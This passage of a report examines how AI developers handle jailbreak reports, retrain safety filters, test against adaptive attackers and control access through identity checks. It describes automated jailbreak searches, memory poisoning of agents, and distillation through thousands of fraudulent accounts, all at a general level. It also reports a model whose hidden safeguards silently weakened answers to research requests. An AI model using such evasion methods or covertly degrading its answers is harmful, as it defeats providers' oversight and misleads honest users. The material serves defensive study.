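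Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to make flaws easier to report. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) had already called for shared reporting infrastructure and better protection for researchers. A finder using FLARE-AI first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the site directs the finder to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the finder fills in at least six fields and gets a standard, machine-readable report. The site suggests recipients, and the finder chooses among them.

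One possible recipient is CERT/CC, whose experts will review the reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with every affected company, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. This could save the finder most of a day of filling in forms. But when Zhu and colleagues launched FLARE-AI in July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It also can't make a developer accept a report, reproduce the fault or repair it, and those steps probably take longer than the forms.

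The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also arranged an agreement that lets its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share information about jailbreaks. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors. Developers may do so privately, but how much they use the agreement isn't public.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to go further and set up an independent clearinghouse. It would take reports all year, check who submitted them, and grade them by a standard that all the developers helped write. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at once, and set a deadline for repairs. Afterwards it would help the finder publish and would pay them a reward from a fund the developers contribute to. CNAS would give much of this work to CAISI and the NSA. A government body can draw on classified knowledge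 of threats, but foreign developers and researchers may be less willing to trust it with working attacks.

A clearinghouse will have trouble choosing the deadline. Suppose a jailbreak affects five developers, and each independently has an 80% chance of closing it within 30 days. The probability that all five finish in time is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A short deadline will therefore often expose the slowest developer's users, while a long one keeps everyone else waiting. A clearinghouse would also hold a collection of unrepaired bypasses that attackers would want to steal. FLARE-AI limits that danger by not storing reports centrally, but a body that grades attacks and follows up on repairs could hardly avoid storing them.

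### The missing figures on time to fix

No developer appears to publish how long it takes to fix the jailbreaks that people report. According to Brown and Jaycox, Google received over 140 reports about its generative AI products in the first year of its bounty, and about one in six led to a change. They gave no times for these changes, and the bounty excluded jailbreaks. A form that Anthropic opened in 2025 promised a reply, not a fix, within seven days to anyone whose universal jailbreak worked. In the Fable 5 case, a fix for one technique took at most 18 days, under unusual pressure.

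Outsiders can't easily fill the gap. Participants in the biology bounties may know when they reported a jailbreak and when it stopped working, but the secrecy agreement bars them from publishing either date without permission. Anthropic's cyber programme has no such agreement, so researchers who use it could produce the first independent figures.

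## How fixes are made and how long they last

Developers don't publish how long they take to fix a bypass, but they have published a good deal about how they fix one. Researchers have measured how well such fixes work against variants of the same attack, months of new jailbreaks, and attackers who adapt when an attempt fails.

### The steps of a patch

To fix a reported bypass, staff first reproduce it. A complete record of the attack makes this much easier, so OpenAI asks its outside red-teamers to submit one. Staff then decide how urgent the problem is. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic has promised to begin introducing preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. In June it was setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and OpenAI has a 24-hour response programme.

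A filter retrained on a single reported prompt may miss close variants, so developers can have a language model write hundreds of them to train on. They can also mix in harmless requests so that the filter learns what to let through.

The developer then retrains the filter, the model or both. Retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its own refusals are often months behind the newest jailbreaks, as Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) point out in *JailbreaksOverTime*. A developer can update a separate filter much more often, as Anthropic did in June to repair Fable 5.

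Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) describes how the company trains its cybersecurity filters. Staff collected examples of prohibited exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried them most. They then repeatedly added new attacks from automated red-teaming systems. They gave extra weight to long agentic tasks because they think widespread abuse depends on them.

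Before release, the developer runs the new filter on ordinary traffic and counts the harmless requests it blocks. If it blocks too many, staff can raise the threshold, which lets some attacks through, or retrain the filter with more harmless examples. Retraining takes longer, and a developer in a hurry may release the filter first and refine it later, as Anthropic did in June.

Work on a fix continues after release, because further training or any other change can undo it. Developers therefore keep the old bypasses and retry them after each change, which software engineers call regression testing.

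### What a filter can learn from one example

An experiment from November 2024 supports the claim that developers can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) observed that people kept breaking even the best static defences, some within hours of release, and asked how much protection a developer could get by repairing defences quickly instead.

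The researchers used six known families of jailbreak against three models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small open-weight models. A filter checked each request before it reached the model. The researchers gave their defences a few successful attacks from each family and had a language model write 1,000 imitations per family, aimed at other harmful requests. They then compared five ways of using this material: producing rules that match patterns in the text, retraining the filter, training a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts, giving the filter examples of similar attacks each time it judged a request, and adding a protective instruction to the user's prompt.

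Retraining the filter worked best. With one example from each attack family, it cut the success rate of new attacks from those families by 99.6%, and that of altered versions the defence had never seen by 93.6%. The altered versions therefore kept sixteen times as much of their original success rate. If a technique originally worked half the time, an attacker who stuck to it would now need about 500 attempts on average to succeed, while one who switched to an altered version would need about 31.

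The pattern-matching rules also cut the success of the observed techniques more than fifteenfold after one example. They lost much more of their effect on the variants, as one might expect of rules tied to wording.

Most of the benefit came from the imitations. When the researchers retrained the filter on the single examples alone, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time across observed techniques and variants combined. With 1,000 imitations per family, the rate fell to about 1.3%. The quality of the model that wrote the imitations mattered less, though replacing the weakest model with the strongest cut attack success by about 40%.

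False positives rose only slightly, partly because the researchers set the retrained filter's threshold to keep the original refusal rate. They measured refusals on WildChat, the collection of real chatbot conversations, and used other conversations from it in training. The original filter was probably never trained on WildChat, so some of the improvement may come from training the new filter on similar harmless requests.

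The researchers had also prepared the variants in advance, and nobody studied the repaired filter to find a way around it. The 93.6% therefore measures how far a fix extends beyond the reported technique, but is weak evidence of how long it lasts. Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who knew how the repair system worked might design attacks to evade it.

They also describe when quick repair is enough. Someone has to notice the attack, which is easier if most people who find jailbreaks are well-meaning and use techniques similar to those criminals use, or if people try a jailbreak on something trivial before using it for something dangerous. The harm must also take many exchanges to bring about, because if a single answer can cause it, the fix comes too late.

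### How quickly a filter goes out of date

Jailbreaks also change without anyone targeting a particular filter, as people share new ones and drop those that have stopped working. Piet and colleagues measured the effect with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023. They trained a filter on the first month's data and did not update it. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

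The researchers then retrained a filter every week, treating the current version's labels for new requests as if they were correct. Only the first month's labels came from people. With the filters set to block 0.1% of harmless requests, weekly retraining cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%. In their tests, this worked as well as having people label every past request each week.

A filter could improve by training on its own guesses because these jailbreaks changed slowly. A filter trained on this week's jailbreaks recognises most of next week's slightly altered ones, and training on those prepares it for the week after. If a completely new kind of jailbreak appears, the filter labels it harmless, and the next version trains on that wrong label.

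Piet and colleagues therefore built a second detector that needs no training. It separates the suspected jailbreak from the original request, attaches the jailbreak to requests known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers them. With both flagging 1% of harmless requests, this detector missed 4.1% of jailbreaks and the retrained filter missed 0.2%. But the detector caught some new kinds of attack that the retrained filter missed. The researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts, since it raises too many false alarms to retrain a filter automatically.

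The data only approximate what a provider sees. The harmless requests came from real conversations, but many of the jailbreaks came from a website where people posted and voted on them. For each day, the researchers sampled jailbreaks from the site in proportion to their votes, assuming that popular jailbreaks are the ones people use. They left out attacks that were spread over several messages or written by computer programs. They also assumed that attackers didn't know about the filter or didn't try to evade it.

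The study covers people who copy jailbreaks from the internet, and weekly retraining seems to be enough against them. Its data are three years old, and no comparable measurements exist for 2026. If jailbreaks now change faster, a filter would go out of date sooner and need retraining more often.

### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker uses the result of each attempt to adjust the next, learning a little more about the safeguard's limits each time. If the safeguard never changes, this knowledge accumulates and only the attacker benefits from it.

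Providers can hide a safeguard so that attempts to get around it reveal less, but honest users then can't tell why an answer is worse. Anthropic hid one group of safeguards on Fable 5 but soon made them visible. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, the company explained that visible safeguards take time to build because they have to withstand probing by users, while hidden ones could be narrower and released sooner. It called its choice to hide them "the wrong tradeoff".

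The alternative is a safeguard that also learns. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) tested one in September. After an AI agent finishes a task, a second model judges whether the result was harmful. If it was, the system writes a short rule on what to check for and how to respond, and files it under any more general rule that covers it. Before the next task, the system adds the rules most relevant to the request to the agent's instructions. Updates take effect almost immediately because the model doesn't need to be retrained.

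The researchers compared this system with four fixed defences on a standard set of harmful requests. Some attacks used prompts written in advance. In others, one of two attack programs revised its prompts based on the defended model's replies, up to a fixed number of attempts. The table shows how often each kind of attack succeeded against the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Defence | Prepared attacks | First adaptive program | Second adaptive program |
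|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 50.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.2% | 39.9% | 97.9% |
| SafeHarbor | 9.6% | 35.2% | 93.4% |
| DRIFT | 16.6% | 50.7% | 79.7% |
| GuardAgent | 18.2% | 47.4% | 87.8% |
| Self-updating rules | 3.1% | 7.8% | 17.8% |

Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta, stopped about two-thirds of the prepared attacks that would otherwise have worked, but only a fifth of those from the first adaptive program and almost none from the second. A developer who had tested it only with prepared prompts would have greatly overestimated it. Some of this difference is not due to adaptation, because the adaptive programs were also more effective against the undefended model. The self-updating system stopped more than 80% of the otherwise successful attacks in each group.

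The self-updating system's advantage was much smaller on stronger models. With GLM-5.2, the first adaptive program succeeded 8.5% of the time against the self-updating system and 10.1% against the best fixed defence. With Kimi K3, the figures were 10.5% and 13.9%. Differences of this size may be noise. The second program, for example, succeeded more often against GLM-5.2 with GuardAgent (38.4%) than with no defence (30.3%). The self-updating system did clearly better against the second program on GLM-5.2, where the program succeeded 7.1% of the time, compared with 23.1% against the best fixed defence.

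The experiment was also easier for the defence than real use would be. The system started with no rules and then met a concentrated stream of attacks, so nearly every input was worth learning from. On a commercial service, the judge would have to pick out attacks scattered among millions of harmless requests, and the resulting rules might interfere with ordinary work. The measured effect on ordinary work was modest. On one test, the agent completed 89.7% of harmless tasks both with and without the defence, and on another, the defence lowered its score from 67.3% to 63.1%.

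A safeguard that learns from its users also gives attackers a new target. Le and colleagues cite research in which attackers influenced an agent's later behaviour by planting misleading experiences in its memory. Someone might try to teach the system a rule that blocks honest users. The system also writes a rule only after an attack has succeeded, so, like any quick repair, it doesn't prevent the first successful attack.

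### Retesting with old bypasses

Developers now generate many of their own attacks. OpenAI retried old jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra, tested systematic variations of them, and ran automated searches for new ones. The part of this red-teaming that was measured took about 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip, not counting the computing used by the attacking models.

In an OpenAI test, Astra refused 91.5% of cybersecurity jailbreaks and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI ran the test with its filters off, so the figures measure the models' own refusals and not the finished product's. The gap was far wider in biology, where Astra refused 97.3% of the jailbreaks in OpenAI's high-risk category and Sol refused 5.8%.

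Gaps like these can appear even when a new model is no better than the old one. Suppose two models each refuse 90% of attacks, and their weaknesses are unrelated. If testers collect 100 attacks that got past the older model and try them on the newer one, the newer model will refuse about 90. The older model's score on the same set is zero because the testers chose only attacks it had failed to refuse.

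OpenAI's set is less extreme, since Sol refused more than half of the cybersecurity prompts. But it targets earlier models, and OpenAI warns that scores on it don't represent ordinary traffic. As a precaution, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker model that wasn't used in Astra's training, so Astra can't have scored well merely by learning one attacker's patterns. The selection problem remains, because the set contains no attacks designed for Astra.

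A separate OpenAI test comes closer to measuring resistance to new attacks. Automated attackers talked with the model and adapted their strategy to its answers, and the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help across a set number of attempts. This standard is demanding, since a model that refused 91.5% of independent attempts would refuse eight in a row only about 49% of the time. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models on this test, against attackers quite unlike those used in its training. That result is better evidence of general improvement than the 91.5% figure, though the attackers were still OpenAI's own.

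The tests of Astra with its full safeguards show most clearly what regression testing misses. OpenAI found no material loss of protection against old jailbreaks, and neither the previously reported cybersecurity jailbreaks nor systematic variations on established attacks led to a successful exploit on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Those results alone would have made the safeguards look almost perfect. But searches for new techniques found further jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then put measures in place against them.

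OpenAI's searchers could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, so an outsider might have taken much longer to find the new jailbreaks. Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, even though they could see at which stage the safeguards blocked them. This may be because they had less time or computing power than OpenAI's systems.

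### Fixes that loosen a filter

Developers also fix filters that block too much, and these fixes can let attackers back in. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that it had cut diverted biology requests for Fable 5 by 85%. That figure alone doesn't show whether the filter became more accurate, because Anthropic could have achieved the same cut by raising the old filter's threshold, which would also have let more harmful requests through.

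Anthropic retrained the filter on new rules. The original had blocked almost all of biology, so the new filter could allow a lot more harmless material and, quite plausibly, still catch nearly as many dangerous requests. But Anthropic offered little evidence of this beyond saying that the filter still "generally" triggers on such research. It gave no figure for the requests the filter misses and no results from people trying to evade it.

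Minor jailbreaks usually extract only material within the safety margin. If a developer narrows that margin, a jailbreak of the same strength may extract something dangerous. The developer should therefore repeat its jailbreak tests as well as check that the filter still catches plain harmful requests.

The evidence was much better a month later, when Anthropic reduced false positives in cybersecurity with Fable 5.1. The new filters blocked far fewer defensive programming tasks than Fable 5's had at launch, but more than Claude Opus 5's. Part of the change came from a new policy rather than better recognition. Fable 5.1 lets all users look for flaws in a program's source code, which defenders usually have. It still blocks searching for flaws in compiled programs, the form in which software runs, because attackers are more likely to work that way.

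Anthropic then checked whether the filters still caught harmful requests. The filters flagged every example in a test covering all its harmful categories. This is reassuring, but it also means the test has become too easy to reveal a small decline.

The company also tested the model with an automated attacker that could make up to 400 calls per session. The attacker could detect when a filter had blocked it and return to an earlier point to try something else. An attack succeeded if a program verified that it had completed a concrete harmful task. Anthropic had recently changed this test, so it also ran the new version on the older models, a comparison the biology announcement didn't include. Fable 5.1 was about as hard to defeat as Fable 5.

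Outside testers reached similar conclusions. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1, sent more than 6,500 requests, and found no universal jailbreak. A second company, 10a Labs, ran over 6,700 prompts without getting anything an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker obtained useful information for 2 of 200 questions, both dual-use.

In four of Trajectory Labs' sessions, however, the testers produced a working exploit for a publicly known flaw. Fable 5.1 had supplied only material that Anthropic's rules allow, and a less capable model had helped with the rest. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as much without Fable 5.1. If so, Fable 5.1's help made little difference. Retraining the filter would not have prevented the exploits, because the filter was applying its rules correctly.

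### The cost of an attack and the cost of a fix

People who argue that defenders must lose usually point to cost. An attacker needs only one bypass, and FAR.AI's search found universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 for between $102 and $206 in four of its five subjects. The developer has to pay staff to reproduce the bypass, retrain a filter, test it, release it, and retest it after every later change. Honest users also have requests blocked. If each new bypass costs a few hundred dollars and each repair costs tens of thousands, attackers can apparently keep going longer than developers can.

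Automated testing changes this ratio if one repair also stops many related attacks. Suppose, using invented figures, that a bypass costs $300 to find and $30,000 to fix, a ratio of 1 to 100. Suppose also that the fix reduces the success of variants by 93.6%, as in Peng and colleagues' experiment, and that an attacker's costs rise in proportion to the number of attempts needed. The next bypass of that kind would then cost about $4,700 to find, and fixing it would cost only about six times as much. After a second equally effective fix, finding a bypass would cost more than fixing it.

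This calculation is too favorable to the defender, because an attacker would respond to a well-repaired weakness by looking for a different one. OpenAI's searches for new techniques still found jailbreaks after variations on old ones had stopped working. The ratio therefore depends on how many separate kinds of weakness a model has and how hard the next one is to find, and nobody has measured either.

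Automation also helps both sides. FAR.AI's cheap jailbreaks and UK AISI's February attack on Anthropic's filters came from automated searches. Developers have an advantage in such searches because they can see their model's reasoning and every filter's output, and their accounts don't get banned. They can also afford far more searches. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, the 200,000 chip-hours OpenAI reported would cost $300,000, a small expense for OpenAI but more than most criminals would spend.

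If one example and a thousand machine-written imitations are enough to train a filter, a company that shares a single jailbreak with its competitors could save each of them the cost of discovering it. The competitors would still have to pay for their own retraining and testing. There is little evidence that companies share jailbreaks regularly.

A fix can also be worth making when it costs far more than the attack. Repairing a hosted model stops everyone who has copied the bypass, and each attacker who wants to continue must find or buy another. Whether the repair is worthwhile depends on how its cost compares with the harm it prevents, so even a very expensive repair would be justified for a jailbreak that helps with biological weapons. The gap in cost between fix and attack is a bigger problem for ordinary misuse, such as password theft, because each incident does limited harm and a stricter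 filter would block many people doing legitimate security work.

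## Checks on who may use a model

A safety filter can't distinguish a hired security tester from a thief who sends the same request, so providers also control access through payment, identity checks, regional bans, limits on bulk use and programmes for vetted users. People get past these controls with false names, borrowed accounts and stolen credentials, often without having to bypass the model's safeguards.

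### What the provider knows

| Control | What the provider checks, and when | What it may still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | A working means of payment, when the user subscribes | Whether the card is stolen |
| Identity check | A photo ID and sometimes a selfie, before certain features or after a warning sign | What the person intends, and who uses the account later |
| Regional or ownership ban | Technical signs of location, and a company's registered details | Where a hidden user really is, and who controls the company |
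| Limit on bulk use | The number and pattern of requests, during use | Whether many accounts have one operator |
| Account ban | Past behaviour, after suspected misuse | Whether the person has come back under another name |
| Trusted access | Identity, employer and professional record, before access | Whether each task is legitimate |

Identity checks are recent and still uncommon. Anthropic introduced them in April 2026 for a "small number of cases", according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. The user must present a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* rules out photocopies and digital IDs. Someone who applies on behalf of an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number.

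Those details identify a company but don't necessarily show who owns it. Ownership matters because Anthropic refuses commercial access to customers in China and to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. It also couldn't reliably check nationality, so it responded to the June export order by cutting off everyone.

Regional bans also fail when users hide where they are. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) describes more than 10,800 relay servers that help people in China conceal their identity from American AI companies. The 80,000 in the headline is presumably a broader count.

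### Trusted access

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, initially gave some 40 hand-picked technology companies and other institutions access to Claude Mythos Preview, an early model in the Mythos line, for defensive work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records a later expansion to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. That brought the total to roughly 200 by early June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*.

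A company can examine 200 organisations closely, but most people who defend software work outside them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* takes applications instead and has had three tiers since October.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Target for a decision | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days | None by default |
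| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | None, since Anthropic reviews each case with the US government | 25 |

Applicants for Defense Access prove their identity and describe their work. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access can show an accreditation or recent credit for finding a flaw. If it has neither, it needs a year-old business registration, at least two certified testers, public information about its services, and a redacted report, work contract or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up in a public register, and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

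Other conditions depend more on the applicant's word. Organisations state that they use secure logins and, for the higher tiers, that they check their employees' backgrounds. Anthropic's software enforces some of the login rules. Anthropic can hardly verify that someone with authority over a system approved each test, so it asks in-house teams to confirm this. The attackers in Cisco Talos's logs made similar claims to get past refusals, but they did so anonymously, whereas a vetted firm that lies risks its reputation and business.

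OpenAI's cybersecurity programme started in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and the company later added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The two main levels are now Daybreak Blue, which is for individuals and organisations doing defensive work, and Daybreak Red, which is for organisations doing advanced testing. Applicants may have to describe their security skills and the work they want to do. GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users and refuses less only for Red users. Users need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model.

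OpenAI also requires an individual with Blue access to have two secure ways to sign in. At least one must be a physical security key whose credential can't be copied to another device, but the other can be a passkey, such as one saved on a phone. Ordinary identity checks establish who opened an account but not who is using it now. The sign-in rule partly addresses this, since an attacker who steals only a password shouldn't be able to get in. It doesn't stop a verified user from letting someone else use the account or carrying out a request for them.

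Access has opened more slowly in biology. For its biology programme, OpenAI checks an applicant's identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and whether the research fits the institution's mission. In August, Anthropic's filters still kept professional biologists off the Fable models, and the company had only just enrolled the first participants in an access programme developed with the US government. R&D World reported that in September the programme was open by invitation to selected American organisations. Life scientists can now apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

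### Fraudulent accounts and model copying

The largest documented evasion of these controls involved companies that wanted to copy a model's abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers of collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. It attributes over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax, made through a total of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

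That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, or seven or eight a day if spread over three months, which is normal for a programmer. The actual load was uneven, since Moonshot made its 3.4 million exchanges through hundreds of accounts. But the average shows that a limit on each account achieves little when an operator can open thousands of them.

The individual requests could look harmless too. Anthropic's example is a prompt to act as an expert data analyst and explain the reasoning in full. It becomes suspicious only when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic therefore looked for links between accounts, including shared payment methods and synchronised timing. It attributed the campaigns to the three developers "with high confidence", partly because technical records matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The accused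 companies compete with Anthropic, and outsiders can't inspect the account data. However, some other companies had seen the same operators on their services. Just Security reports that OpenAI also told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

Many of the accounts came from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests to disguise it. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Safeguards against copying therefore have to work from the day a model is released, because an organised operator will already have accounts.

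Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. That is the best published evidence of timely detection, but Anthropic didn't say when any of the three campaigns began, how long each ran before discovery or how many of the 24,000 accounts it closed. Banning an account also doesn't recover the answers already collected.

In response, Anthropic began sharing technical evidence with other AI companies and cloud providers. It also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that operators of fraudulent accounts had used most. Two of those routes exist to help researchers, so the fraud also made access harder for legitimate researchers.

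By September, the reported copying had grown. Anthropic accused seven China-based developers of copying Claude, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). One campaign by Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges, about nine times as many as the three February campaigns combined. The operators used stolen credit cards and illegally obtained access keys as well as fraudulent accounts. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but the Alibaba campaign evidently grew very large before it ended.

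Moonshot and DeepSeek appeared in both disclosures, which suggests that the first round of bans didn't keep them out, although some of the activity disclosed in September may predate those bans. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026), Anthropic also accused developers of secretly sending their customers' prompts to Claude and passing off the answers as their own. In that arrangement, Anthropic doesn't know who wrote the prompt, and the customer doesn't know that Claude is answering.

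Some countermeasures favour established fraudsters over new ones. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic blocked a known way to extract the model's reasoning, but only for developer accounts opened on or after launch day. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the company wanted to limit disruption to existing customers and would extend the change to everyone with future models. Until then, a reseller with thousands of older accounts could presumably still use the method.

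### When a ban is worth more than its cost to the operator

A simple calculation shows why operators come back. If a fraudulent account costs c to set up and handles n exchanges before the provider closes it, the account adds

c ÷ n

to the cost of each exchange. Take the February average of 670 exchanges and suppose, purely for illustration, that an account costs $5. It then adds less than a cent to each exchange, and all 24,000 accounts cost $120,000. If an identity check raised the price of an account to $100, the addition would be about 15 cents and the total $2.4 million. An individual might give up at that price. A company that hopes to save much of the cost of developing a leading model probably wouldn't.

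The provider can achieve the same effect by closing accounts sooner. If it caught each one after 34 exchanges instead of 670, even the $5 account would add about 15 cents to each exchange. Faster detection spares honest customers from having to show a passport, but the provider has to recognise a pattern from very few requests, which increases the risk of banning honest customers by mistake.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for cyberattacks between March 2025 and March 2026. These were only the cases with enough detail to analyse, so the total was higher. The share of actors that Anthropic rated medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, or Anthropic may have got better at finding the dangerous ones. In the announcement,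 Anthropic doesn't say how long these accounts were active before the bans or how many of their owners opened new ones.

Deciding which accounts deserve the closest attention has also become harder. The least skilled attackers in the group used about 16 different techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. Because AI can supply the techniques, the number used is a poor measure of a person's skill. Anthropic found it more informative to look at whether someone had built a system that could carry out several stages of an attack with little human help.

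### Stolen keys and leaked access

An attacker who steals an honest customer's credentials also gains the trust that customer has earned. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that people were using its customers' API keys, the secret codes that connect a program to a paid account, to generate prohibited content. The thieves had collected the keys from public websites, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. Microsoft sued ten people that December, about five months later.

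In an amended complaint in 2025, Microsoft identified developers in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam as part of a network it calls Storm-2139. Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* says the alleged output included sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. Microsoft also alleged that one defendant had what appeared to be stolen Google keys. If so, cancelling the keys at one company would have left the group with access to another.

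No identity check on the account holders would have prevented this, because they were real customers. Short-lived keys help more. Anthropic's verification programme limits organisations with Defense Access to keys that expire within seven days, and it will stop accepting keys for that tier on 15 December. The lawsuit may deter others, since it named people who had worked under aliases. But five months is slow when a provider can change a filter in hours or days, and an American judgment may be hard to enforce in Iran.

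Access to restricted models can leak in a similar way. Tech Brew (2026) reported that members of a group on Discord, a chat service, told Bloomberg they got into Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Glasswing. One member's job at an Anthropic contractor helped the group get in. Fortune (2026) reported that the group had used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg's report appeared about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. It didn't confirm the group's account at the time.

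If that account is right, Anthropic's careful choice of Glasswing members did not keep the group out, because the group came in through a supplier. Its two weeks of undisturbed use also suggest that nobody was checking the model's traffic closely enough against the list of approved users.

Giving more people trusted access makes a leak more likely. Suppose 200 organisations each give access to 75 people, which is Anthropic's limit for Red Team Access, and each year one person in 10,000 misuses it or loses control of an account. The figures other than 75 are invented. With 15,000 users, there would be an average of 1.5 incidents a year, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − e^(−1.5), or about 78%. This is why a provider has to keep monitoring people it has already vetted.

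### Identity and monitoring together

*Know Your Scientist* (2026) makes the same argument for biology by comparing AI providers with banks, which verify customers when they open an account and then monitor their transactions for signs of money laundering. A bank needs both checks because monitoring can reveal a crime by a verified customer, and verification lets the bank tell who committed it. The proposal would rely on research institutions to vet their own scientists, which they already do through hiring, training and ethics review. That would save the provider a good deal of work but leave independent researchers without anyone to vouch for them.

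Filters and identity checks also affect different attackers. A filter can stop someone the provider has never heard of, but a blocked attacker loses only a little time and can try again. Someone who has shown a passport risks losing access permanently and perhaps being prosecuted. That risk deters employees of a known firm much more than it deters a foreign company working through a reseller.

Anthropic combines identity checks with monitoring by generally requiring data retention in its verification programme, though organisations that already have an exemption can keep it. Until Anthropic's system for storing logs with the customer is ready, these organisations are identity-checked but not fully monitored.

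Cloud partners make these checks harder to apply. The fraudulent accounts in the February campaigns were spread across other companies' cloud platforms as well as Anthropic's own service. Anthropic's verification programme normally requires staff to review automated warnings, which they can't yet do on one of those platforms, Amazon Bedrock. For now, only organisations with a data retention exemption can use the programme there. OpenAI doesn't allow Daybreak users to resell access or pass it on to outsiders. Anthropic lets a security firm use its programme for clients if the firm gets separate approval and the clients never prompt the model themselves.

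### Objections from users and researchers

The immediate objection to Anthropic's identity checks concerned privacy. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access 'certain capabilities'* highlighted the company's promise not to train its models on users' faces. Windows Report's *Anthropic May Require Some Claude Users to Verify Identity With Government IDs* noted that the company may store a template of a user's face geometry, which some jurisdictions treat as biometric data. It also noted that Anthropic gives no specific examples of what triggers a check.

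Anthropic replies that it collects only what it needs and uses the data to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations. Persona, an outside company, holds the photographs, and Anthropic looks at them only when necessary, for instance to review an appeal. These promises cover what the two companies choose to do, but the photographs could still be stolen from Persona, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may have to hand data over in response to a valid legal demand. The vague triggers may make evasion harder, but users also can't know beforehand whether they will have to show a passport to keep using the service.

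The checks also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. Individuals can't apply for either company's red-team tier, however skilled they are. Daybreak isn't available in every region. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. The company also removed some individuals' Blue access because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to apply again, but didn't guarantee they would regain access. Both companies point out that people without approval can still use the standard models, which is reasonable for routine work but doesn't help someone whose work the filters block.

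AI researchers protested loudest when Anthropic tried to hold back competitors without checking who anyone was. Hidden safeguards on Fable 5 weakened its answers to requests about building leading language models. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, but an academic and a competitor can ask the same question about training methods. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison (2026) objected to a model that silently corrupted its replies to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's own goals. Anthropic gave up the secrecy after the protests. It could try to separate academics from competitors by vetting them, as it does with security testers, but academics would then have to prove their affiliation before getting help with ordinary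 research.

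## What audits can see, and when

Companies supply most of the figures on their own filters, repairs and identity checks. Outsiders check some of these figures, but what they learn depends on how much access and time the company gives them. They usually examine one version of a product that the company keeps changing.

### Who examines safeguards, and on what terms

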